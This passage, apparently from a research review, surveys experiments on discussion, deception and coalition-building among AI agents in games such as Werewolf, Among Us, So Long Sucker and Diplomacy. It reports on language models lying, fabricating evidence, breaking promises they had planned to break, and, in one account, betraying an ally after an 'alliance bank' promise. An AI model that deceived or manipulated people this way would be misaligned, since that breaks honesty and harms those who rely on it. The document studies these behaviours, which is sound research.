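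A fair comparison keeps the models, rules, role assignments, private information and number of turns the same with and without discussion. It also gives players the same chance to think, because a language model that writes a speech before voting reasons as it writes. Without discussion, it may vote worse even if nobody learned anything from the speeches. When He and colleagues replayed four of their games without discussion, they tested for this by adding a version in which the models reasoned privately.

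In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents choose jobs and use up energy, discussion also uses energy. Agents survived longer when discussion was switched off, but only because they saved that energy.

Chance also affects who wins. In Survivor, one of He and colleagues' four games, when the same deals were played twice with discussion both times, the winner changed in 73 percent of them. Comparing a few games with discussion to a few without it would therefore show large differences due only to chance.

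### When a group loses its evidence

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind with language models. Players search a four-room house for a key that lets them escape, but one of them is secretly a killer. Anyone in the same room as a murder sees it happen. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement, then they all vote at once on whom to banish.

O'Gara ran 100 games with discussion and 100 without for each of two OpenAI models. With GPT-3.5, the group banished the killer in 32 percent of games without discussion and 43 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the older GPT-3 Curie, the share rose from 33 percent without discussion to 55 percent with it, a difference that chance is much less likely to produce.

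With discussion, players who hadn't seen the murder were better at identifying the killer, because a witness could tell them who it was. Witnesses already knew who the killer was, so discussion could only mislead them. Witnesses played by Curie voted for the killer 82 percent of the time without discussion and 70 percent with it, while those played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly. O'Gara attributes Curie's drop to the killer's lies. But innocent players also spoke, and a longer prompt may have confused a weak model. Running the game with only the killer silenced would show how much its lies mattered.

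In He and colleagues' experiments, removing discussion hurt the group less when players' actions left evidence behind. In Werewolf, it raised the Werewolves' average win rate from 56 to 73 percent. In The Resistance, where players still see the proposed teams, votes and mission results, the evil side's average win rate rose only from 59 to 70 percent. The effect also varied widely between models. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96 percent of their Werewolf games with discussion and 30 percent without it. When they could reason privately instead, they won only 22 percent, so the drop probably wasn't caused by losing the chance to reason.

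### Why talk helps even when nobody has evidence

*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) compared silence with discussion in Mafia games that had no detective. All the players were copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and after each game they rewrote private strategy notes for the next one. Both conditions used the same role assignments.

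In these games, no member of the town starts with any evidence to share. Braverman and colleagues proved that in that case, discussion can't help the town against perfect opponents. But in all nine combinations of town and mafia size, the town found mafiosi more often when everyone wrote a statement at the same time than when there was no discussion. With 46 players, five of them mafiosi, the town won 70 percent of games with discussion and 29 percent without.

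Huang and Xiao's formulas imply that a town of this size would win about 44 percent of games by voting at random, so the silent town did worse than chance. The mafiosi knew one another and could see everyone's past votes, which may have let them steer the vote without speaking. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

Discussion helped partly because the mafiosi gave themselves away. In the first games, before anyone had notes, 91 percent of ordinary citizens announced their role, but only 30 percent of mafiosi claimed to be citizens. The first day's votes hit mafiosi about three times as often as chance would. Mafiosi could have removed this clue by falsely claiming to be citizens, but it faded because the citizens mostly stopped announcing their role within two rounds of rewriting their notes. Discussion still beat silence over the full series of games, so this clue can't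 explain the whole benefit.

More discussion didn't always help, and its effect depended on how it was set up. With 70 players, the full set of statements no longer fit into the model's memory, so each player read eight random statements per day. The town voted less accurately than in silence and won 10 of 40 games instead of 16. When each player read twelve statements, the town won 18 games, although its votes were still no more accurate than in silence. In the smaller games, having players speak one after another instead of all at once removed most of the benefit of discussion.

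These changes also upset the balance between the teams, which makes win rates hard to compare. Huang and Xiao estimated that in a game of 16 players, both sides would have an even chance with 2.6 mafiosi if the town voted at random, 2.4 if players were silent, and 3.7 if they made simultaneous statements. A game with three mafiosi therefore favors the mafia when players are silent and the town when they make statements. Researchers who want to know whether silent mafiosi play well could first adjust the number of mafiosi so that both versions are equally hard.

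### Do stronger models win by persuading?

O'Gara also had four OpenAI models play against one another in every combination of killer and innocent players. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the group banished the more advanced killer less often than the less advanced one. More and less advanced killers both committed about 1.4 murders per game, and someone witnessed about a fifth of them. Players who hadn't seen the murder were usually less likely to vote for the more advanced killer. O'Gara concludes that more advanced models win mainly by being more persuasive.

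The results show a gap between the two GPT-3 models and the two newer ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than a steady increase in the ability to deceive. The more advanced model was the better killer in all 16 comparisons across that gap, but in only two of the other eight. GPT-3.5 was a better killer than GPT-4 on most measures.

The case for persuasion also depends on ruling out other causes, and the more advanced killers did act differently. They usually waited longer before their first murder, and more innocent players escaped. Running the same 24 comparisons without discussion would be a better test, because if the more advanced killers lost their advantage, persuasion would be the likely source of it. All four models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

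Rewriting the discussion instead of removing it could separate the effect of persuasive wording from that of evidence. *Beyond Survival* (2025) describes an experiment that turns Werewolf conversations into neutral summaries, which keep every claim, speaker and vote but drop commands and other pushy language. If a model judges players more accurately from the summaries, the original wording probably misled it. The summaries still include false claims, so the experiment doesn't measure the full effect of lying.

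### Training agents to listen and speak

Discussion helps only agents that know how to use it. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play a simplified Among Us without examples of human play. Four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice before the vote. Before the discussion and after every message, the software prompts each crewmate to say whom it would vote for at that point. These answers don't affect the game, but they are used in training.

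The first is to teach crewmates to listen, by training them to minimize a listening loss of −log p, where p is the probability a crewmate gives to the true impostor. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, while one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Like the Hidden Agenda agents, these crewmates learn from the correct answer during training but don't have it when they play.

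The second is to teach them to speak. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. A speaker's reward is

B after the message − B before it.

Suppose three crewmates put the probability that the impostor is guilty at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and after a message they put it at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. Sarkar and colleagues reversed this reward when training impostors, so an impostor gained by moving crewmates away from the truth.

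The complete training objective for crewmates is to minimize

L_RL + λ_L × (listening loss) − λ_S × (speaking reward),

where the two λs set how much each part counts. L_RL covers ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus a penalty for drifting away from the original model's English. A further term trains the model to predict what it will observe next, which helps keep its messages in ordinary language.

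Sarkar and colleagues then left out parts of this objective to see which ones mattered. Without training, the model won less than 20 percent of its games as the crew, and so did a version more than four times as large. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped a lot, but agents trained this way still voted almost at random. Adding the listening loss helped a lot more, and adding the speaking reward helped a little. The fully trained crew won about twice as often as the crew trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning. Against impostors trained to beat it, the fully trained crew won between 51 and 56 percent of games.

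All these agents could talk, so the experiment measures the value of training them to communicate, not the value of discussion itself. It also shows that an on/off comparison can understate the value of discussion when agents haven't learned to use it. For that reason, removing discussion from the agents that voted at random would probably have changed little.

In some training runs where all the crewmates learned together, they settled on a convention of staying silent and voting for whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. This won nearly every game at first, but an impostor that knew the convention could beat it by staying quiet too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behavior fixed, so that the others had to play with a partner that didn't follow the convention.

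The trained crewmates also lied. They often made up evidence against the real impostor, because the reward depended on whether a message moved the others toward the right answer, not on whether it was true. These lies helped the crew in training, where the software had a record of who the impostor was. In a real game, a crewmate who suspected the wrong player could get an innocent player ejected by lying in the same way.

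### Deceiving without speaking in Minecraft

Impostors can also mislead the crew between meetings, when nobody can talk. *Lies We Can See* studies deception both during and between meetings in MineAmongUs, its Minecraft version of the game. The eight players, two of them impostors, are models that can process both images and text. Each crewmate has three tasks. The usual rules for winning apply, and the impostors also win if 200 steps pass.

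The researchers built ARIA, a harness for changing one part of an agent at a time: what it sees, how it remembers, how it plans, whether it reflects after meetings, and how much tactical advice its prompt contains. They held what agents see constant, gave each of the other four parts two settings, and tried all 16 combinations. With two models, two kinds of crew and three repeats, this came to 192 matches.

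Two of the researchers used 48 game records to identify 23 types of deceptive act, 11 nonverbal and 12 verbal. A language model then labeled the matches, and its labels agreed with the human labels almost as well as the two people's labels agreed with each other. For each behavior, the table shows the correlation between the number of times impostors did it in a match and whether they won. The second set of matches comes from a comparison of different models.

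| Impostor's act | Type | 192 harness matches | 576 matches between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing when nobody is watching | Nonverbal | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Fleeing after a kill | Nonverbal | +0.41 | +0.37 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Nonverbal | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Turning a target's words against them | Verbal | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Accusing an accuser | Verbal | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Inventing an alibi | Verbal | −0.02 | +0.04 |
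| Pretending to do a task | Nonverbal | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Nonverbal acts have the strongest links with winning in both sets, but which acts those are depends on the comparison. Pretending to work had almost no link with winning in the harness matches. It stood out only when the researchers took 12 models that played 1,152 matches and compared the three that won most often as impostors with the three that won least often. The top three pretended to work 12.6 times per game and the bottom three 1.9 times. Across these six models, the correlation between pretending to work and win rate was 0.72, higher than for any other act.

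Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the researchers chose them from the two extremes. One of the top three, Kimi-K2.5, pretended to work only 3.8 times per game and relied more on false claims in meetings. So pretending to work is one way to win, but a model can do well without doing it much.

None of these correlations shows that deception caused a win. Impostors usually need to kill to win, so the number of unwitnessed kills partly reflects the total number of kills. A more informative test would compare impostors with the same number of kills to see whether those who killed unseen did better. The weak results for verbal deception are also ambiguous. The crew won 105 of the 192 matches, but only seven by voting out both impostors. The impostors' lies may have prevented more correct votes, or the crew may have voted badly anyway. Similarly, no type of verbal deception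 predicted who won in Milkowski and Weninger's text-only games.

The researchers compared the two channels but didn't remove either. Playing the same matches without meeting chat would show whether the nonverbal acts are enough on their own.

The harness also told agents in text where the other players were, or had last been, anywhere on the map, which human players aren't told. When the researchers limited impostors to what they could see from their own position, the impostors made no kills in ten games. In the five of those games played by GPT-4.1-mini, there were no bodies to report and no meetings, so the impostors had no chance to lie either. MineAmongUs therefore shows nonverbal deception by agents that are told other players' current or last known positions, and current models may not manage it from only what they can see.

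### When players lose a way to coordinate

Removing discussion can do the most harm when nobody needs to lie. At the end of Dead Last, another of the games He and colleagues replayed, three finalists can share the prize if they all propose the same split. With discussion, 40 percent of these finals ended in agreement, compared with 2 percent without it. The finalists would hardly need free conversation to agree, since one player could suggest a split and the others could accept it. Copies of Cicero, by contrast, gained little from messages in Diplomacy, perhaps because they could already infer a lot from the board about what the others would do.

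In *The Energy Society*, agents also chose the same job as another agent much more often when they couldn't hold discussions. They used less energy, but didn't spend what they saved on harder, better-paid jobs.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit in repeated games with two players and two possible actions. Agents switched actions 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time when they could send non-binding messages. Agents that could send messages also settled more often on the same action as their partner and earned more. The effect was about as large in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has a reason to exploit the other in any single round, as across all the games.

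The benefits of communication are less clear when agents can attack each other. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini build industry and armies, raid their neighbors, and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers also falsely told the agents they could restore it. In some runs, agents could announce whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn.

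| Outcome | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Average share of agents surviving | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Announcements seem to have helped the group avoid collapse, although more of its members died. But the survival figures are partly misleading. Without announcements, 40 percent of runs ended in collapse, so the average survival rate of 65 percent must include agents that were still alive when the biosphere ran out. The collapsed runs also stopped early, which left agents less time to eliminate each other.

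The comparison also changes more than one thing. In some of the runs with announcements, the researchers also told agents they could lie, showed them how truthful their neighbors had been, or did both. When the researchers added only announcements, the average survival rate was even lower, at 26 percent. Showing agents their neighbors' records reduced the share of runs that ended in collapse from 13 percent to zero, so announcements alone don't account for the whole improvement.

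Even when nobody had told the agents they could lie, they did not follow through on 44 percent of their announcements. Bhandary and colleagues count an announcement as a lie if it doesn't match the agent's action a turn later, so the figure may include honest changes of mind.

Explicit permission to lie raised the share to 65 percent, which is better evidence that agents sometimes misled their neighbors on purpose. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17 to 34 percent of announcements. At most about 2 percent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, although this may be partly because agents didn't promise peace very often. The share of peace promises that agents broke would be a better measure of how far their neighbors could trust them.

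## How do agents form and break coalitions?

Broken promises show only how some coalitions end. To follow a coalition from start to finish, researchers need to record who joins, how the members split their gains, how long they cooperate, and who leaves first. Leaving is the hardest part to interpret, because a player who stops helping a partner that has already attacked them hasn't betrayed anyone. Two allies in Diplomacy may also attack each other on the same turn, in which case neither left first.

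Observers also can't tell from actions alone whether a partner is loyal or waiting for the right moment to betray. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what agents do, what reasons they give and what they tell each other in 24 games that mix cooperation and conflict. Its measures include alliance stability and deception rate. Some models cooperated while giving opportunistic reasons in private. Those reasons are evidence of a plan, but a model may not state its real reasons, and another language model scored the stated ones.

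### What is each member worth?

To judge how members split a prize, we need some estimate of what each one contributes. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. For player i, it is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of players, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of players who joined before i, and v is the value of a coalition. In the games below, v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one.

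Suppose three players have weights of 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota of 5. Any two players can win together, so whoever joins second completes the winning coalition. Each player is second in two of the six possible joining orders, so each has a value of 1/3. The heaviest player therefore has no more bargaining power than the lightest, despite having twice the weight.

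With a quota of 6, the players with weights 3 and 2 can no longer win together. The heaviest player now completes the coalition whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. Each of the others completes it only when joining second, after the heaviest player, which happens in one of the six orders. The values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### Agents that bargain over membership and shares

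Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Shapley value with what trained agents got. The five agents had weights averaging about 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15, so it usually took three members. The agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights and were tested on new sets.

In the first of two environments, Propose-Accept, the software picks an agent at random to propose a team and a division of the prize. If everyone on the proposed team accepts, the game ends and they receive their shares. If anyone refuses, the game either continues with a new proposer or ends and no one gets anything. The agents can't explain an offer or promise a future favor.

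The trained agents' shares were strongly correlated with their Shapley values. But when some agents were much more powerful than others, the strong ones got less than their Shapley value and the weak ones got more. The fit improved when the weights were more equal, but this is an easy test, because agents that ignored the weights and split the prize equally with random partners would also match the Shapley value when everyone had the same power.

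The agents' difficulty wasn't in working out who was powerful, since giving them everyone's Shapley value left the pattern unchanged. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble finding good strategies while all the others were learning too. The bargaining rules may also have contributed. Suppose the players with weights 4, 3 and 2 are bargaining over seven points with a quota of 6, and there is only one round. Any player offered one point should accept, because refusing leaves them with nothing. The proposer therefore keeps six points and gives one to a partner. The heaviest player gets six points when it proposes and one when either of the others does, for an average of

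(6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.67 points.

The heaviest player's share is 38 percent of the prize, compared with a Shapley value of 67 percent, because every player has the same chance to propose. More rounds should help the heaviest player, which can refuse a poor offer and wait. Bachrach and colleagues calculated optimal play for a fixed number of rounds and found that the results correlated with the Shapley value but did not match it exactly.

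In another test, a hand-written bot replaced one trained agent. A bot that aimed for a share proportional to its weight averaged 17.8 percent of the prize, and one that used Shapley values averaged 18.5 percent. Trained agents reportedly averaged 20.3 percent, although five players dividing one prize can't average more than 20. The bots were weak opponents because they turned down half of the offers that gave them exactly their target share.

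The second environment, Team Patches, replaces proposals with movement. Agents walk around a 15-by-15 grid, and those standing on the same colored patch form a possible team. Each agent displays the smallest share it will accept. For example, if the prize is seven points, agents with weights of 7 and 8 who demand three and four points have a deal. Agents with weights of 6 and 9 who each demand four points have enough weight, but their demands add up to eight points, more than the prize.

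The agents' shares again roughly followed their Shapley values, but starting position mattered too. When the researchers started the heaviest agent away from the patches, its share fell sharply because weaker agents had time to make a deal before it arrived. The Shapley value doesn't account for starting position because it depends only on which teams can win.

In both environments, the game ends as soon as a team agrees, and the software pays out the agreed shares. These experiments can therefore show who joins and how they split the prize, but not how long an alliance would last or who would desert it.

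### Why learning agents miss an alliance that would help them

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which three players compete for a fixed prize and two of them can gain at the third's expense.

In their Matching game, three players each choose one of two actions, here called heads and tails. If all three match, each gets 1/3 of a point. Otherwise, the one who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The table gives the payoffs for two of the players, Lea and Max, when the third always chooses heads. Lea's payoff is listed first.

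| | Max chooses heads | Max chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lea chooses heads | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| Lea chooses tails | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Lea and Max do best by both choosing tails, but tails is risky. If Max chooses tails with probability x, Lea's average payoff is x/2 from tails and x/2 + (1 − x)/3 from heads. Heads is better unless Max is certain to choose tails. Learning agents that are not certain to choose tails at the start gradually shift to heads and end up with 1/3 each.

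In what Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma, two players would gain by cooperating, but each either fears being let down or is tempted to exploit the other. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions and found such a dilemma in 54 percent. They counted a game if the dilemma arose under any of 11 strategies for the third player, so an agent would not necessarily face it that often in play.

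They then tested learning agents in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips of their own color. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to someone else or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie share it. If all three players only discard, each gets 1/3 of a point. Two players who trade chips get 1/2 each, but either can accept a gift and then give nothing back.

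In ten training runs, the agents quickly stopped giving and settled for the three-way tie. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a bot that copied a second agent's behavior, the second agent learned to give chips to the bot, and the two shared the point. So the agents could learn to keep up an exchange with a partner that reliably reciprocated, but they didn't start one themselves.

The researchers next let agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner, and the action it would take in return. If two agents submitted matching contracts, the software forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, they consistently shared the point and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed for partners, and agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

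In another version, agents could break a contract, but the software fined them one point if they failed to act on it within six steps. Agents still learned to form alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and broke whatever they signed, which would have taught them never to sign anything. To prevent this, the software pushed pairs of agents toward randomly chosen contracts during training.

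These contracts let agents propose an exchange and also enforced it, so the experiments don't show whether proposals alone would have helped. Testing the same agents with non-binding offers would separate the two effects. In the Diplomacy experiments described earlier, agents that punished broken contracts could keep most partners honest without enforcement by the software.

### So Long Sucker in silence

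So Long Sucker should be a better test of how alliances end, because players need one another's help but only one can win. According to De Carufel and Jerade, the game was meant to capture the belief of two of its inventors, Nash and Shubik, that people are inherently selfish. The player with the most chips doesn't necessarily win, so a player who looks weak may still be a dangerous partner.

Sharan trained agents on a version without negotiation. Each player started with five chips, and a player who had none left on their turn was eliminated, since nobody could rescue them. All four players learned through one shared neural network. Agents trained with the best of three methods averaged 108 points out of a possible 200 or so, while random play scored −9.

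An agent gained up to five points for a legal move, with the amount falling after the first 16 moves, and lost points for an illegal one. The agents therefore learned most of the rules, but the points don't measure alliances, and Sharan didn't measure whether agents favored a partner or turned on one. Sharan describes their play as often reactive rather than strategic.

### What changed when language models could talk?

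*Deception Scales*, a January 2026 project published by the AI safety organization Apart Research, reports 146 games of So Long Sucker played by four language models against one another. Some games were silent and others allowed chat. The models could also write private thoughts. The table shows how often each model won the shortest and longest games.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
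|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages correspond to 43 short games and ten long ones in each condition. In the short games, Gemini won four times without talk and 15 times with it, while GPT-OSS won 29 times without talk and 14 times with it. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In the long games, Gemini's rise from seven wins to nine could easily be due to chance.

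Gemini's win rate rose as games became longer, from 9 to 70 percent when players couldn't talk and from 35 to 90 percent when they could. The increase was about as large without messages, so it doesn't depend on verbal manipulation. Gemini may simply plan better over a long game. The project's most prominent claim is that the win rate rose from 9 to 90 percent because Gemini's manipulation had more time to work, but those figures compare short games without talk to long games with it.

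Even the like-for-like comparisons need caution. *SLS-Bench v1*, the project's model ranking, warns that the models didn't all face the same opponents in the same settings at the same time, and calls its results "not rigorous." A planned second version would put each model in one seat against the same three opponents, with and without talk, and count promises, trades and broken deals.

### The alliance bank

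*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the project's first article, gives the clearest account of a betrayal in these games. Gemini offered to hold a partner's chips for safekeeping, called the arrangement an "alliance bank," and promised to return them once the board was clear. It later broke this promise, announcing that the bank was closed, and won.

Gemini's promise to return the chips was a lie if it did not mean to keep it, though the article says that Gemini never technically lied. A model's private thoughts can help show what it intended, and the project found 107 cases where they contradicted what the model had told the others. In one case, Gemini told Yellow that the two of them could win together while planning to join Blue in eliminating Yellow and then betray Blue.

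The count is less reliable than this example. Apart Research attributes nine of the 107 contradictions to GPT-OSS, although that model never wrote a private thought. It also counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini, but 89 of them were "look at the board" and 67 were "obviously," and an honest player might also say either. GPT-OSS proposed 156 alliances and Gemini only 23. Apart Research doesn't report how many proposals the other players accepted, how long those alliances lasted or who ended them.

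When four copies of Gemini played 16 games against one another, they never mentioned an alliance bank. They talked about taking turns fairly, and used the word "rotation" 377 times. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. It also notes that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four copies of one model must average 25 percent however they behave. The copies may have cooperated because they all suggested the same plan, without judging anyone's strength. Researchers could test the article's explanation by including one weaker model in the game and varying whether Gemini knows that model's identity.

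A second article, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports that people won 88.4 percent of 605 games in which one person faced three language models. The article argues that people who quit partway didn't do so because they were losing, since only 0.7 percent of them had been eliminated. But 98 percent of them quit before anyone was eliminated, and some may already have been losing.

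The models also failed to unite against the person. When they captured a pile, they targeted another model 86 percent of the time. Two of each model's three opponents were models, so random choices would have targeted another model about 67 percent of the time. The article attributes the human wins mainly to this infighting rather than to people seeing through the models' lies.

### Do matching votes show an alliance?

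In hidden-role games, researchers often look for coalitions in the votes. For *Who's the Impostor?* (2025), Fu ran 90,720 four-player games with nine models. Three players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Fu treated the votes as a network and found a correlation of about 0.87 between a player's centrality in it and "coalition efficiency". Fu interprets a central position as a sign of influence.

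But players can vote alike without influencing each other. Suppose each of the three ordinary players independently identifies the impostor 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Any two of them both vote for the impostor 49 percent of the time and both vote for the third ordinary player about 2 percent of the time, so they agree in 51 percent of games, compared with 22 percent if both guessed at random. A player who is good at reading the descriptions would often vote with the majority and look central, even if it influenced nobody. Similarly, the Crewmate pairs in Hidden Agenda may have voted alike because they saw the same events.

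Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each player for a private vote before anyone speaks, then seeing who changes their vote to match whom. They could also give two supposed allies conflicting evidence. Players who had agreed only because they shared evidence should now disagree more often, while allies might still vote together, even if one of them has to vote against its private belief. If the other ally did the same for its partner in a later vote, the case for an alliance would be stronger.

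Fu also found that players did worse in "team-aware" games than in "team-blind" ones, so knowing who is on the same side is not enough to make models coordinate well. Teammates win or lose together, as in Hidden Agenda, so the game doesn't test betrayal.

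## What do fixed message formats and turn rules hide?

An agent can propose an alliance, or lie about one, only if the game gives it a way to do so. Many researchers limit agents to a fixed list of messages or decide when each agent speaks. These rules can keep some kinds of deception out of the results, and can also make an agent lie when it would rather say nothing.

### A Diplomacy offer in DAIDE

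DAIDE, short for Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment, lets Diplomacy programs by different developers play one another. Its message language uses three-letter words for countries, units, provinces and kinds of agreement. Suppose France wants to send Germany this message:

"Let's stop fighting. If you leave me alone in Burgundy, my army there will help yours get from the Ruhr into Belgium. I hear England is coming for you next, but you didn't get that from me."

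In DAIDE, the offer becomes:

`PRP (AND (PCE (FRA GER)) (XDO ((FRA AMY BUR) SUP (GER AMY RUH) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) MTO BEL)))`

PRP marks a proposal, and AND joins its three parts: France and Germany make peace, the German army in the Ruhr moves to Belgium, and the French army in Burgundy supports that move. Germany can answer YES or REJ (reject).

The translation loses France's condition that it would help only if Germany left Burgundy alone. It also loses the friendly tone, the rumor about England and the request to keep its source secret. The rumor may be the most useful part for a deceiver because it doesn't say when or where England will attack, so Germany may act on it and never be able to show that it was false.

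DAIDE has several levels, and the higher ones allow conditional deals and reports of what another player said. At a high enough level, France could state its condition if Germany's program could parse it, but France still couldn't give a vague hint.

### A Werewolf speech in the AIWolf protocol

AIWolf is a contest, started in Japan, for programs that play Werewolf. It has a natural-language division, but in the original format players use a fixed protocol. The table translates a speech by Ben, the Seer from the earlier Werewolf game, into this protocol, with names in place of the contest's player numbers.

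| What Ben says | Protocol |
|---|---|
| "I'm the Seer." | `COMINGOUT Ben SEER` |
| "I checked Ana last night, and she's a Werewolf." | `DIVINED Ana WEREWOLF` |
| "Everyone, vote for her." | `REQUEST ANY (VOTE Ana)` |
| "Watch who rushes to defend her, and if I'm dead tomorrow, start with them." | No direct equivalent |

Ben can use the protocol to name a suspect, but not to express his last sentence, which is about someone he can't name yet. The village would lose good advice, because Dev, the other Werewolf, does defend Ana.

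When Ana claims to be the Seer, her false messages have the same form as Ben's true ones. The other players can compare the claims with the votes and deaths, but they can't look for the clues in wording that Cui and colleagues found. The protocol also leaves little room for vagueness. A Werewolf who would rather say "I'm not sure about Ben" has to make a definite claim or send SKIP, which passes the turn.

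### Why researchers use fixed formats

A program reads the French offer the same way every time. If Germany accepts, the program can check one order to see whether the army in Burgundy supported the move as France promised. Kramár and colleagues' Mutual Proposal and Propose-Choose protocols allow the same kind of check. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software, which had to find broken promises in English conversations, was much less reliable.

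Fixed formats also make experiments easy to repeat. A researcher can send the same offer to a hundred agents, then change only the country that makes it and send it again. In English, revising a message often changes its tone or emphasis too.

### Agents that must announce a plan

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check to study broken promises. Groups of five language models played six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately wrote down what it planned to do and say. The models then announced their actions one after another, and each chose an action in private. They saw all the results before the next round and rated how much they trusted each other.

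One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five players split a restaurant bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each player gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one player orders the expensive meal, that player gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. Each player therefore has a reason to promise to order the cheap meal and then order the expensive one.

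The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if the player's private plan already differed from it. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis that covers the same experiments, lists how often players broke their announcements when all five were copies of one model. The premeditated share of those breaks is in parentheses.

| Game | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
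|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 98.4% (99.8%) | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) |
| El Farol Bar | 98.6% (100%) | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 65.7% (87.0%) | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 10.2% (27.7%) | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) |
| Public Goods | 87.6% (94.6%) | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) |
| Weakest Link | 25.0% (75.2%) | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0.0% (none) |

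Together, these figures imply that about four in five broken announcements were premeditated. But no model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2's broken announcements were almost always premeditated in the Diner's Dilemma and hardly ever in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. There, it often seems to have announced that it would volunteer and only later decided not to.

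An agent that plans to break its word isn't always trying to gain by deception. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama players announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, almost the full reward for cooperating. The GPT-5.2 players announced "cheap", ordered "expensive", and averaged 2 points. They rated their trust in each other at only 1.0 to 1.2 out of 5, so they probably weren't fooling anyone after the first round.

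The prompts may also have encouraged false announcements. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. The final prompt included a reminder of the plan and a request for the player's "ACTUAL action." Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Promises that the models didn't make

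Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games. The researchers wrote every player's announcement, including the tested model's, and covered the possible combinations for groups of three, four and five players. The model saw all the announcements and then chose an action. The models broke their assigned promises 56.6 percent of the time. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking the promise.

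The design gives every model the same incentives to break promises, so it is good for comparing models. But a model that ignores an assigned promise hasn't necessarily lied, because it never chose to make the promise. A rate of 56.6 percent is also lower than the 67 percent average expected from a model that ignored its promise and always chose the same action, if every announcement came up equally often. Such a model would break its promise half the time in the three games with two possible actions and five times in six in the three games with six.

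OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking and rated how aware the models seemed that they were breaking a promise. For most models, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. This fits the idea that they treated the announcement as unimportant background. When models had to write a plan and make their own announcement, as in *When Agents Lie*, many described the mismatch between the two in advance. The extra stages may have revealed existing planning or caused it.

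### Agents that can say nothing

Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the required announcement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Four copies of GPT-5.4 explored a world with four regions and tried to keep a shared settlement supplied with food and water for ten rounds. Each agent saw only the region it was in. In each round, it wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then moved, gathered supplies, delivered them or stayed put.

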